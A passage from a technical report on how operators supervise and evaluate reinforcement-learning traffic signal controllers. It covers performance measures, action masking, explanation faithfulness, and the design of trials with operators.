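|---|---|---|---|
| 8:10:00.0 | Main-road green begins | | |
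| 8:10:06.4 | Detector on | 8:10:11.4 | Green |
| 8:10:14.1 | Detector on | 8:10:19.1 | Green |
| 8:10:25.0 | Detector on | 8:10:30.0 | Green |
| 8:10:33.2 | Detector on | 8:10:38.2 | Yellow |
| 8:10:36.0 | Main-road yellow begins | | |
| 8:10:40.0 | Side-road green begins | | |
| 8:10:47.5 | Detector on | 8:10:52.5 | Red |
| 8:11:00.0 | Main-road green begins | | |

Three of the five cars arrive on green, or 60%. Without the 5-second adjustment, the software would count four and report 80%.

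The main road was also green for 36 of the 60 seconds, or 60% of the time, so cars arriving at random would have done just as well. The platoon ratio, which is the share of vehicles arriving on green divided by the share of green time, is 1.0 here. On a Georgia dashboard that the National Academies reproduce, 69.8% of vehicles in one region arrived on green, but the "progression ratio" beside that figure, apparently the same calculation, was only 1.06. The rise from 79% to 87% in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Found Predictive Tool Improved Signal Maintenance Effort* (2025) needs the same check, because longer main-road greens would raise the percentage even if coordination hadn't improved.

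A split failure is a green that ends before the queue has cleared. Software can detect one by measuring how long vehicles cover the stop-line detector. If cars cover the side-road detector for 9 of the 10 seconds of green and 4.5 of the first 5 seconds of red, the detector is occupied 90% of the time in both periods, so the queue probably outlasted the green. A low percentage during red would suggest that the last car got through.

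A coordination diagram plots each vehicle's arrival as a dot. The horizontal axis is the time of day, the vertical axis is seconds since the cycle began, and lines mark when the signal changed. If the dots cluster just before the start of green, groups of cars are arriving slightly too early and having to stop. An engineer can often fix this by changing the offset.

These measures fit a learned policy less well. The National Academies note that the older ones don't fully account for adaptive control. A policy that chooses phases in any order has no regular cycle, so the columns of a coordination diagram would vary in height, making any pattern harder to see.

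### Which faults the measures reveal, and how late

The times below are inferred from how the software calculates each measure.

| Measure | Fault it can reveal | Earliest warning | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector-fault events | Broken or shorted loop | When the controller's own test fails | The detector works but watches the wrong lane |
| Missing log data | Lost communications or faulty logging | The next data check | Somebody uploads the data by hand |
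| Phase termination | Detector stuck "on", if greens keep reaching their maximum in quiet hours | The first quiet period | A learned policy ends greens for other reasons |
| Split failures | Green too short for the queue | 5 seconds into the next red | The road never gets a green, so none can fail |
| Wait time | A movement waiting too long | When its call ends, unless the software also reports open calls | A dead detector places no call |
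| Arrivals on green | Poor coordination | After enough cars for a stable figure, perhaps an hour | The main road is almost always green |
| Coordination diagram | Wrong offset for part of the day | After several similar cycles | Cars the detector misses look like light traffic |

Faults can go unnoticed for much longer if nobody checks for them. Utah's software sends daily email alerts, according to the trade magazine Roads & Bridges. Minnesota has replaced summary reports with real-time alarms. If a detector sticks "on" at 9 a.m., the fault might not stand out until the road goes quiet around midnight, and a daily email would reach the engineer the next morning.

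### How state departments use the measures

In February 2025, the National Academies surveyed the transport departments of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, and 42 replied. The survey went to state signal engineers, mostly in central offices, so it provides little evidence about control-room operators or city agencies.

Thirty-five of the 42 departments use signal performance measures. Thirty-three compute them from controller logs, though only six do so at nearly all their signals. Sixteen use measures based on location data from vehicles and phones, and most of those departments also use controller logs.

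Few departments look at the results regularly. Of the 33 with log-based measures, 26 review the reports for possible timing changes only as needed, and three review them daily. Equipment alerts get more attention, with 13 departments checking them every day, but eight don't actively monitor them.

The main obstacle is staffing. Eleven of the 35 departments have nobody dedicated to the measures, and another eight have less than one full-time post. Seventeen offer no formal training. Asked what made proactive signal management difficult, 27 of the 33 chose limited staff and only two chose the practical usefulness of the reports.

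The measures may pay off well in departments that do have the staff. A study for FHWA estimated that Utah's programme had cost about $11.6 million and produced $108 million in benefits. But Utah is one of only three departments that described the measures as strongly integrated into daily work.

These answers weaken the claim that supervision by results suits overstretched agencies, since an alarm is useless if nobody monitors it. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody at these agencies would read an explanation display either.

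### Limits that prevent danger and limits that prevent poor service

Performance measures show a problem only after it has happened, so operators who rely on them also need hard limits that prevent the worst problems.

| Limit | What it does | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and all-red time | Separates conflicting greens | Collisions |
| Pedestrian clearance | Gives people time to finish crossing | Collisions |
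| Conflict monitoring | Switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting greens appear | Collisions |
| Minimum green | Stops a green from ending almost at once | Sudden braking, and time lost to constant switching |
| Maximum green | Ends a green when others have waited long enough | Poor service |
| Coordination limits | Allow only phases that fit the plan for the whole road | Poor service |

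Engineers usually set pedestrian clearance by dividing the length of the crossing by an assumed walking speed. At 1 metre a second, a 14-metre crossing needs 14 seconds. If the policy selects another phase 5 seconds into that period, the change has to wait another 9 seconds.

The conflict monitor (or signal monitor) in the cabinet compares the lamp outputs with a list of signals that may be green together. If two conflicting greens appear, the monitor takes over from the controller and sets the lights flashing, typically within about half a second. Monitors can fail, so Georgia's transport department aims to test every one each year. The monitor won't respond to a ten-minute red on the side road, because that isn't a conflict.

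### Action masking

Action masking removes forbidden phases from the options before a learned policy selects a phase. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) uses it at a simulated four-way junction where the controller chooses among eight pairs of compatible phases.

1. The software works out which pairs are possible now, given the minimum greens, the clearance times and the rule that both main-road phases must end before a side-road phase begins.
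2. The neural network scores all eight pairs.
3. The software replaces the scores of the forbidden pairs with large negative numbers.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities, so the forbidden pairs have almost no chance of selection.

Suppose the example junction's main road has been green for 5 seconds and its minimum is 8. The network scores the main road 1 and the side road 3, which would normally give the side road a probability of 88%. The mask reduces that to zero, so the main road stays green. An attribution of the original scores would explain why the network favoured the side road, but not why the main road stayed green. The reason is the minimum green time, which the display can simply show.

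A mask blocks only the actions its rules forbid. In *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026), the minimum-green rule allows only the current phase until the minimum has passed and then allows every phase, so on its own it would let the main road stay green forever.

Some masks have nothing to do with safety. In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), the mask leaves only the phases that a coordination module permits, so an operator can't assume that a "forbidden" phase is dangerous. *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (2025) proposes adjustable limits so that a city can move gradually from rule-based to fully adaptive control.

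Other researchers leave the limits out of the controller. In *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), the simulator handles timing and safety constraints. A city that installed such a policy would have to enforce the same constraints in its own equipment.

The main advantage of a hard limit is that it holds however well the controller was trained. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a controller trained on one traffic pattern performed worse when the pattern changed substantially. The controller's mask would still have enforced the same minimum green times.

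### How a neglected side road can look healthy

A controller can obey every safety limit and still keep drivers on a side street waiting too long. The reward that Kwesiga and colleagues used adds up the delays of all vehicles, so one car delayed by 300 seconds counts the same as 30 cars delayed by 10 seconds each. In their simulation, average delay fell by 11–32% across movements compared with well-tuned actuated control, so the gains don't seem to have come at any movement's expense, though results might differ at other junctions.

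A maximum green time prevents extremely long waits. Alsaqabi's controller follows a fixed phase order, with greens of 15 to 60 seconds and 3 seconds of yellow. At a two-phase junction, a driver would wait at most about 66 seconds for the next green. These settings also make the controller less flexible, because it must give even an empty road 15 seconds of green.

Without such a limit, an average can hide the problem. Suppose 720 cars an hour use the main road and 240 use the side road, and drivers on both roads wait 20 seconds on average. A new policy cuts the main-road wait to 8 seconds and raises the side-road wait to 50. The average over all drivers falls to 18.5 seconds, so the policy appears to have improved the junction.

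The performance measures can look even better if the side road never gets a green, because all main-road cars then arrive on green, the side road has no split failures, and its wait-time record stays open.

A dead detector on the side road has a similar effect. It reports no cars, no calls and no queue, and because the policy and the measures both rely on its data, they agree even if cars are waiting. Georgia had this kind of difficulty when it introduced the measures, because it lacked accurate independent data to check them against.

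Georgia aims to keep 95% of its detectors working. If each junction has eight detectors and failures are independent, meeting that target would still leave about a third of junctions with at least one failed detector, or roughly 170 of the 500 that an operator supervises.

### Independent data and alarms for each movement

Supporters can answer much of this with better alarms. The signal log alone shows how long the side road has gone without a green, so a warning after three minutes would work even if the detector had failed. It would sometimes go off when the road was empty, but an operator could check for that on a camera.

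Another alarm could flag detectors that have registered no cars for an unusually long time. At rush hour, a car reaches the example junction's side road every 15 seconds on average. If cars arrive at random, the chance of none in two minutes is about 0.03%, which would produce about 40 false alarms an hour across 4,000 equally busy detectors. Waiting four minutes would nearly eliminate false alarms, but another 16 cars would arrive in that time. In the earlier example, 4 cars were already waiting when the detector failed, so the queue would reach 20, half the length that blocks the next junction. Real cars arrive in groups, so the alarm might need a longer wait, and on a road with one car every two minutes it would need about half an hour.

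Location data from vehicles and phones provides a check that doesn't rely on detectors. Maryland uses it to rank junctions by delay every day, and often finds problems before residents call. But it works worst on quiet side streets, where few vehicles supply data. If 5% of vehicles do, a road with 240 cars an hour has data from 12 of them, and a road with 20 has data from one. The National Academies also point out that such data can't directly identify a failed detector or show how long pedestrians wait.

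People can measure what the equipment misses. In one evaluation listed by the Federal Highway Administration, staff stood at junctions in Atlanta and counted side-street queues. In another, researchers in Florida timed pedestrians with a stopwatch. These methods produce good evidence but are too laborious for daily supervision.

Together, these checks would catch most neglected side roads and failed detectors without explaining any decision. Many agencies don't have them yet. The National Academies say tools that find trouble spots by movement still need to be developed, as do more automated alerts.

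### When an operator still needs a reason

Suppose an alarm shows that the side road has waited four minutes, every detector works and the controller has broken no limit. The policy may be neglecting the road, in which case a green would help. Or it may be holding cars back because the street they would enter is full, in which case a green could block the junction. A camera will show which is happening if it covers that street. If the cause is several junctions away, the operator needs to know what the policy was responding to before deciding whether to intervene.

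Complaints raise a similar problem. Twenty-six of the 35 departments use performance measures to handle calls from the public. The measures can confirm that a resident waited four minutes, but with a learned controller they can't show why, or whether it will happen again. An engineer who wants to prevent another long wait also has to work out whether to change the reward, the limits or the training data.

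Performance measures for conventional signals already include some reasons. Twenty-two departments regularly use the phase termination report, which shows whether each green gapped out, maxed out or ended to keep the road coordinated, and which phases the controller skipped. An engineer can trace each of these short explanations to a setting. A learned policy that changes phase because another phase scored higher produces no equivalent entry, so a city that replaces its actuated signals with one would lose explanations it may not realise it was using. Developers could restore some of them by logging whether each change came from a hard limit or from the policy.

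## How an explanation interface is tested

Supporters of the four approaches disagree about three things that researchers can test: whether a displayed reason accurately reflects what produced the decision, whether it helps operators override the right decisions, and whether operators can use it in time.

| Approach | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
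| Showing inputs | Changing the top-ranked inputs changes the phase, and operators with the bars catch more false detector readings than operators with only cameras and alarms | Operators catch no more faults, or assume that a top-ranked queue is getting served |
| Showing consequences | Forecasts for both phases are accurate, and operators get better at spotting when the other phase is preferable | Operators follow wrong forecasts |
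| Readable rules | Engineers correctly predict the phase in unfamiliar traffic and fix bad rules quickly | Engineers misjudge what a short rule will do |
| Measures and limits | Operators with good alarms do as well as operators who also get reasons | Reasons still help operators who have good alarms |

Support for measures and limits is the hardest to establish, because a small trial will often find no difference even when one exists.

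### Faithfulness

Researchers can test faithfulness without participants. They usually remove the input that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the controller's scores change. At the example junction, the attributions were 6.5 for the main-road queue and −1.5 for the side-road queue. Setting the main-road queue to zero changes the preference from 5 to −2, so the side road gets the green. Setting the side-road queue to zero raises the preference only to 6 and leaves the phase the same, so the ranking passes the test.

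Checking that the attributions add up to the preference is a much weaker test. Methods that guarantee the right total pass it automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Attributions of 2.5 and 2.5 would also add up to 5, but they would wrongly show the side-road queue as favouring the main road.

The removal test has two common versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after removing the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those inputs. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a small drop on the sufficiency test. Different faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines.

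Suppose a loop detector and a camera both count the main road's cars, and a controller uses the higher count. The main road gets 6 points for its queue and 2 for already being green.

| Input named in the explanation | Drop after removing it | Drop after keeping only it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's count | 0 | 2 |
| The existing green | 2 | 6 |

An explanation that names the existing green scores better on comprehensiveness, while one that names the loop scores better on sufficiency. Removing the loop and the camera together would cut the score by 6, so grouping the measurements from each approach solves the problem in this case.

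Similar reversals occur with real software. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution methods on controllers that play video games. In a lunar-landing game with eight inputs, the researchers' own method, TabularSHAP, ranked first of seven when they blanked out the top-ranked inputs, and TabularLIME ranked fifth. When they added a little random noise to those inputs instead, TabularLIME ranked first and TabularSHAP fifth. A developer who reports only one faithfulness score may have chosen the one that favours their method.

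Blanking out an input can also create impossible traffic, as in the earlier example of a wait without a queue. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a model to be trained on the kind of altered input used in the test. A traffic simulator makes such inputs fairly easy to produce, because researchers can take the four cars off the side road and let the detectors report the new queue and waiting time together.

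Even a good score doesn't identify a single correct explanation. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of vehicle routing, changing the top-ranked stop changed the decision about half the time. Three attribution methods scored almost equally on this test, though they highlighted different kinds of input. The study also ran the test on networks with random weights, which is a useful check because an explanation that scores as well on an untrained network can't be describing anything the network learned.

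Researchers can test a lookahead display by simulating both phases in traffic that includes something the forecast left out, such as a blocked lane. A readable rule needs a faithfulness test only if it explains a neural network rather than running the lights itself. The test checks whether the rule's choices match the network's.

### Stability and computation time

An explanation is stable if a small change in traffic changes it only slightly. Xiong and colleagues divide the proportional change in the explanation by the proportional change in the inputs, and take the largest result among similar inputs. If a fifth car joins the four on the side road, that queue grows by 25% and its attribution also changes by 25%, from −1.5 to −1.875, so the ratio for that change is about 1. Their measure ranged from about 1 to 55 in the four games whose inputs were lists of numbers rather than images. Operators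 might well stop reading bars that jumped that much whenever a car arrived.

However, some explanations should change suddenly. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) questions the assumption that a model processes numerically close inputs in similar ways. At the example junction, with 12 cars on the main road, the two roads tie for green when 24 cars are waiting on the side road. A display that never changed would get a perfect stability score, but if it gave a reason for main-road green at 23 cars, the same reason would be wrong at 25.

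Random sampling can also make an explanation unstable. If the policy gives the main road a probability of 52% and the side road 48%, there is about a one-in-three chance that most of SPOT's 100 draws will be for the side road. The path labelled as the controller's choice would then start with a phase the controller didn't choose. Building the tree repeatedly for the same traffic would show how often this happens.

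The time needed to compute an explanation can vary widely between methods. On a desktop computer, all seven methods that Xiong and colleagues tested took less than 0.15 seconds to explain a lunar-landing decision. In a basketball game with 520 inputs, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, while two other methods took about 10 seconds. If explaining a signal controller's decisions took as long, one such computer running TabularSHAP could explain the 100 decisions a second that an operator supervises, but either of the slower methods would need about 1,000 computers. Their explanations would arrive after the signal had made two more decisions, though that delay wouldn't matter to an engineer answering a complaint.

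TabularSHAP is fast partly because it explains a set of decision trees that imitate the controller. Its attributions may be wrong wherever the trees and the controller differ.

### Tests with people

A faithful, stable and fast explanation may still be useless to an operator. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation.

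One test asks participants to predict the controller's next action. The explanation can't include the answer, so the test doesn't suit a display that shows the next step. Participants can also do well by guessing. If the main road gets 75% of the greens, someone who always answers "main road" will be right 75% of the time. A harder question is how many cars the side road would need to get the green. At the example junction the answer is 25, not the 18 that the attribution bars might suggest.

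Researchers can also plant a fault, such as a dead detector or a full exit road, and ask participants to find it and name the cause. Naming the cause matters because an operator could catch every fault by overriding everything. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models that checked recommendations. They recorded whether each rejection named the requirement the recommendation had violated.

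Xiong and colleagues describe a real fault in a fighting game, where a computer-controlled character failed to combine two moves. Attributions showed that the controller had received an input marking one move as unavailable, and developers traced this to a programming bug. A traffic signal controller that receives a false detector reading has a similar problem. But Xiong and colleagues had no comparison group, so the developers might have found the bug just as quickly without the attributions.

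Appropriate reliance means accepting the controller's decisions when they are sound and overriding them when they are not. To measure it, researchers can ask participants for their own choice, show them the controller's choice, and let them answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: when the participant was wrong at first and the system was right, how often the participant switched.
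- Relative self-reliance: when the participant was right at first and the system was wrong, how often the participant kept the original answer.

Suppose an operator switches to the controller's choice in 27 of 30 cases where the controller is right (90%), but keeps their own choice in only 2 of 10 cases where it is wrong (20%). That operator mostly follows the controller, whether or not it is right. A drawback of this test is that operators must write down their own choice first, which they don't normally do on shift and which may make them think harder.

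Testers should measure response time from the start of the fault to the override, and their results must include faults that nobody noticed. In the earlier example, the queue was long enough to block the next junction nine minutes after the side-road detector failed. An override in the tenth minute would be too late, even if the operator understood the cause perfectly.

Researchers can measure workload by asking operators to rate their effort or by giving them a side task, such as answering phone calls, which people do more slowly when they are busy. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening and what will probably happen next. To test it, researchers can pause the simulation, hide the screens and ask which roads have queues and which detectors have failed. In a network of 500 junctions, a detailed explanation of one could distract the operator from the rest, so the questions should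 cover junctions that the operator wasn't studying.

### Why ratings are not enough

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), 100 people recruited online saw four types of explanation for controllers that played Ms. Pac-Man. They had to work out which of four goals each controller was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

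| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting influential inputs | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants said they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they used the sentence. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the forecast lowest, but it produced the second-best results.

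Each person answered only four questions per explanation, and a game is very different from a control room. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that ratings can't replace a test of performance. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had already warned about this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

Reported trust is even less informative, since an explanation that raises trust in a faulty controller makes supervision worse. Satisfaction ratings mainly help identify displays that people dislike or find confusing. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), for example, participants supervising a ship's navigation system generally found contrastive explanations effective and satisfactory. Those ratings suggest that people would use the display, but they don't show whether people would accept the right manoeuvres.

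### A trial of 200 decisions

Counting how many decisions operators judge correctly can also be misleading. In a hypothetical trial, operators judge 200 controller decisions, 40 faulty and 160 sound, without explanations. They also judge a similar set with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions overridden | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Sound decisions overridden | 16 of 160 | 40 of 160 |
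| Accuracy | 82% | 74% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Total cost | 216 | 160 |

The explanations lowered operators' accuracy, and operators would have reached 80% by never overriding anything. However, missed faults fell from 20 to 12, while needless overrides rose from 16 to 40. If a missed fault counts as 10 points and a needless override as 1, the total penalty falls from 20 × 10 + 16 = 216 to 12 × 10 + 40 = 160.

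Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. Operators may have got better at telling faulty decisions from sound ones, or they may have become more willing to override. The theory assumes that each decision makes an operator suspicious to some degree, and that faulty decisions arouse more suspicion on average. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by faulty and sound decisions, measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the basic model, in which suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of decision. The criterion (c) describes how much suspicion an operator needs before overriding. A positive value means the operator is reluctant to override.

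Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In this trial, H is the share of faulty decisions that operators override, and F is the share of sound ones they override. d′ is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Without explanations, d′ is z(0.50) − z(0.10) = 0 + 1.282 = 1.28. With explanations, it is z(0.70) − z(0.25) = 0.524 + 0.674 = 1.20.

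So the operators became readier to override, but no better at telling faults from normal operation. The small fall in d′ could easily be chance, since the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 even if all the decisions are independent. The change in the criterion is too large to dismiss as chance.

Telling the operators to override more often might have worked just as well. If they had kept their original sensitivity and made 40 needless overrides, they would have caught about 29 faults, one more than they caught with explanations.

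The lower cost is also less impressive than it looks, because faults are so common in the trial. An operator who overrode all 200 decisions would miss no faults and make 160 needless overrides, which also costs 160. If only 1% of decisions were faulty and the override rates stayed the same, the cost per 1,000 decisions would be 149 without explanations and about 278 with them, compared with 100 for never overriding. At these prices, the explanations save money only if more than about 7% of decisions are faulty.

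Similar shifts have appeared in real experiments. Benk and Miller gave 290 lay people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. People who received an AI recommendation with an explanation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI help, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′.

Chen and colleagues found a shift towards rejection when five language models checked another program's restaurant recommendations. The models caught at least 99% of the errors with or without explanations, but as the explanations became more detailed, one model's rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. People may not react the same way, but the result shows why a trial should count needless overrides separately.

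### What a sound trial needs

Researchers first need to define a faulty decision. They could call a decision faulty if, in a simulation starting from the same traffic, another phase reduces total delay over the next five minutes by more than a set amount. They should also count decisions that leave anyone waiting beyond an agreed limit, because total delay can be low even when a side road is neglected. Before the trial, they need to decide how heavily to weight missed faults and needless overrides, or they could choose whichever weights make the display look good.

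The participants should be working operators, who know what normal traffic looks like and have other duties. Each operator could use every display, with the order varied between operators, so that differences between people don't distort the comparison. In Benk and Miller's study, people with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Experienced operators may therefore still become too ready to override.

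The workload should also be realistic. An operator with 500 junctions can't judge decisions one at a time, so researchers could divide the shift into five-minute periods and record whether the operator intervened at each junction in each period. That gives 6,000 observations an hour.

Faults in a trial should be rare, because operators who expect a fault in every five decisions will search much harder than they would on a normal shift. But rare faults make for a long trial. If one observation in 1,000 contains a fault, an operator will see six an hour. Reducing the margin of error on d′ from 0.7 to about 0.3 would take roughly 160 faults for each display, or 27 hours of operator time.

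A trial needs at least two control groups. One should have the same cameras, detector alarms and controls as the explanation group, but no explanations. The other should have all of that plus a good performance display, showing the time since each road's last green and warnings about growing queues. Without the second group, the trial couldn't show whether a benefit came from the explanations or just from having more information, so it couldn't settle the dispute over whether operators need reasons.

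Finally, some explanations should be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that an AI system can be right while its explanation is wrong, and the reverse. A trial should therefore include all four combinations:

| | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | The operator should accept it | A needless override suggests that the explanation misled the operator |
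| Faulty decision | The operator should override it | A missed fault suggests that the explanation hid the problem |

If operators perform equally well with correct and wrong explanations, they probably aren't using the content. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examines whether people respond to an explanation's whole content, a few details or simply its presence. Trials should use wrong explanations only in a simulator, since nobody should give operators false information about a live junction.

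### What published evaluations include

The two signal displays in this table fall well short of such a trial.

| Element | SPOT (Gozlan and Goldman) | MARLens (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Working operators | No participants | No: students and researchers |
| Realistic number of junctions | One, simulated | Four, simulated |
| Rare faults | One staged lane blockage | None planted |
| Control group without explanations | No | No |
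| Control group with a performance display | No | No |
| Deliberately wrong explanations | No | No |

Gozlan and Goldman don't report how long SPOT takes to produce its advice, so it's unclear whether an operator could use it in time.

In the MARLens study, the students could ask the researchers for help while using the display. In one task, the students chose a traffic state themselves and explained the controller's decision. This was a reasonable test of whether they could operate the software, but not of whether their explanations were right.

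The papers on Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues' queries, the Traffic Signal Plans Explorer, SymLight and PPL-TSC report no user tests either. The problem extends beyond traffic. Towers and colleagues cite a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

Zhang and colleagues say the lack of a directly comparable system limited their evaluation, but they didn't need one to include a control group. Half the students could have worked with only the traffic replay and ordinary charts. Training run 17, in which two junctions never gave north–south traffic a green light, would have been a suitable test case. The researchers could have timed how long each group took to notice the problem and checked whether the students named the right cause.

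## Whether explanations help operators in control rooms

The closest evidence from road traffic comes from motorway ramp meters, the signals that control how quickly cars join a main road. *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) tested how well people check a computer's recommendations for these signals. Only three working operators took part in its three laboratory experiments. One experiment added reasons to the recommendations, but they were much simpler than attribution bars or a lookahead display, and no learned policy was involved. The results are therefore better evidence on how people check automated advice than on whether the explanation methods proposed for adaptive signals would help.

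Railway signallers have worked with automated control for decades, so rail has better evidence on experienced staff. However, rail researchers compared levels of automation and observed signallers at work but did not test explanations.

### Checking advice about ramp meters

Morar worked with the traffic control centre in Grenoble, France. Its ramp meters followed a fixed schedule by day and time, and operators couldn't adjust them. Under a planned system, software would set the metering rates from live traffic and operators would look for its mistakes. A city that replaces fixed-time signals with adaptive ones changes its operators' job in much the same way.

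In the first experiment, the screen had four panels: the recommendation, a map of the ramp, a graph of its recent traffic and metering rate, and a diagram of 17 ramp meters. Participants were supposed to accept the recommendation only if all four panels concerned the same ramp and the graph supported the advice. Panels about different ramps simulated late or corrupted data. Each participant judged 32 recommendations. Only 8 met both conditions, so someone who rejected all 32 would have been right 75% of the time.

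| Participants | Overall accuracy | Right answers when the advice was correct but the panels disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Grenoble operators | 97%, 97% and 100% | All or nearly all of 8 |
| 3 best students | 97% to 100% | 8 of 8 |
| 13 other students | 69% to just under 95% | About 1 of 8 |

The 13 weaker students were good at spotting wrong advice. Their typical mistake was to accept correct advice without noticing that some panels were about another ramp.

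Morar tracked the eyes of seven students, including five of the weaker ones. Weaker and stronger students both usually looked at three or four panels, but the weaker students spent a larger share of their time on the graph. They may have stopped checking once the graph agreed with the advice.

The same mistake could easily happen with an explanation of a signal's decision. A screen might show attribution bars for one junction beside the camera picture from another. If both main roads are busy, the bars will look convincing, and an operator who checks only whether they fit the chosen phase will accept them. Most of these students skipped a comparison that the instructions told them to make, so operators may also skip the harder one that defenders of attribution expect them to make, between the named inputs and the street. Software could prevent this particular mismatch by checking that every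 panel refers to the same junction.

The operators did better than most of the students, even though setting ramp rates was new to them too. Their habit of comparing several screens may have helped. But only three operators took part, and three students did equally well after brief instructions, so this is weak evidence that experience helps people avoid the mistake.

### What reasons added

The second experiment directly tested the effect of giving reasons. Morar analysed the answers of 19 undergraduates, who each judged 128 ramp-metering cases. The computer was right in 25% of one half of the cases and 81% of the other half. Sometimes it answered first, and sometimes the student did. Students always made the final choice between the two answers, and nobody told them whether they had been right.

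In half the cases, the computer also gave a reason for its answer, and the student had to select a reason, including the source of the information. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reading a reason from the effect of having to select one.

| Measure | Answer only | Answer and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Median decision time | 5.98 s | 9.5 s |
| Median accuracy, computer right 81% of the time and answering first | 100% | 93.75% |

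Reasons slowed decisions by about 3.5 seconds, or 59%. This result is fairly solid because it held at both levels of reliability. The true slowdown may have been larger, since Morar excluded each student's slowest cases, about 12% of the total, and some of these were probably the hardest.

The loss of accuracy is less certain. Each student judged 16 cases in each combination of conditions, so a fall from 100% to 93.75% is one extra mistake. An initial test across all conditions found no significant differences in accuracy. The loss appeared only when Morar analysed the results for the more reliable computer separately. With the unreliable computer, reasons made no significant difference to accuracy.

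Morar had expected that recording reasons would improve students' accuracy by making them think again, but some students said afterwards that they had treated the form as a separate task. An operator who has to record a reason for every override might likewise complete the form without reconsidering the decision. A display that only shows the operator a reason would take less effort, so it could add well under 3.5 seconds.

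### Accepting a computer's answer too readily

*Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017), the published account of the same experiment, reported that students tended to accept the more reliable computer's suggestions even when those suggestions were wrong. The figures in the thesis suggest that the tendency was mild. The students' answers matched the computer's in a median of 81% of cases. Someone who made no mistakes would also have matched it 81% of the time, while someone who copied every answer would have matched it 100% of the time. In the quarter of results with the most agreement, the match was at least 85%.

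Adding reasons didn't change how often people's answers matched the computer's. This experiment therefore provides no evidence that a simple reason makes people more likely to copy a computer or more independent of it.

Average accuracy was 94% with the more reliable computer and 90% with the less reliable one. Most students evidently learned to ignore bad advice without any feedback, which is encouraging. But results varied more with the less reliable computer, and Morar suggests that some students couldn't tell how unreliable it was. A group of operators can therefore have high average accuracy even if one of them follows nearly all of the computer's advice.

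It might also help to hide the controller's choice until the operator has committed to one. Morar and Baber reported that the order of the answers affected performance, but Morar found no such effect in the later thesis, so the experiment doesn't settle whether this helps. The approach would be impractical for routine signal decisions, but it could work for an engineer reviewing a few complaints.

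### A better layout

Rearranging the screen had a larger and more useful effect than adding reasons. In the third experiment, Morar gave 24 people with no traffic management experience two displays with the same information. One kept the ramp readings in a separate window, and people had to open the camera picture themselves. The other put the readings on the map beside the ramp and switched to the right camera automatically. Participants judged 60 recommendations from a computer that was right 20%, 50% or 80% of the time.

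| Measure | Separate windows | Combined map |
|---|---|---|
| Median time before opening the list of possible actions | 7.12 s | 2.63 s |
| Median time to choose and submit an action | 5.89 s | 7.04 s |
| Median total time | 14.30 s | 10.05 s |
| Median accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Average usability score out of 100 | 49 | 69 |

The combined map saved more than 4 seconds per decision, all of it in the first stage. The differences in accuracy and reported workload were not statistically significant.

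With the combined map, median accuracy was 95% when the computer was right 80% of the time, but 85% when it was right 20% of the time. With separate windows, the computer's reliability made no significant difference. Morar suggests that too much integration might make people complacent. This is plausible because a tidy display makes advice look well supported, but each block had only ten decisions, so the 10-point gap amounts to a single decision.

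The result is a good argument for showing operators of adaptive signals the detector status, queues and camera picture together before adding reasons. But the same layout won't suit every operator. Starke, Baber and colleagues (2017) tracked the eye movements of five operators in a live road traffic control room and found that they preferred different information sources. Morar adds that operators' search strategies depended on their experience and on national and local priorities. A display that always starts with the same reason could hinder an operator who normally starts with the camera.

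### Railway signallers under three levels of automation

The main rail experiment used experienced staff and a realistic training simulator. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, recruited six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. Each spent half an hour at each of three levels of automation:

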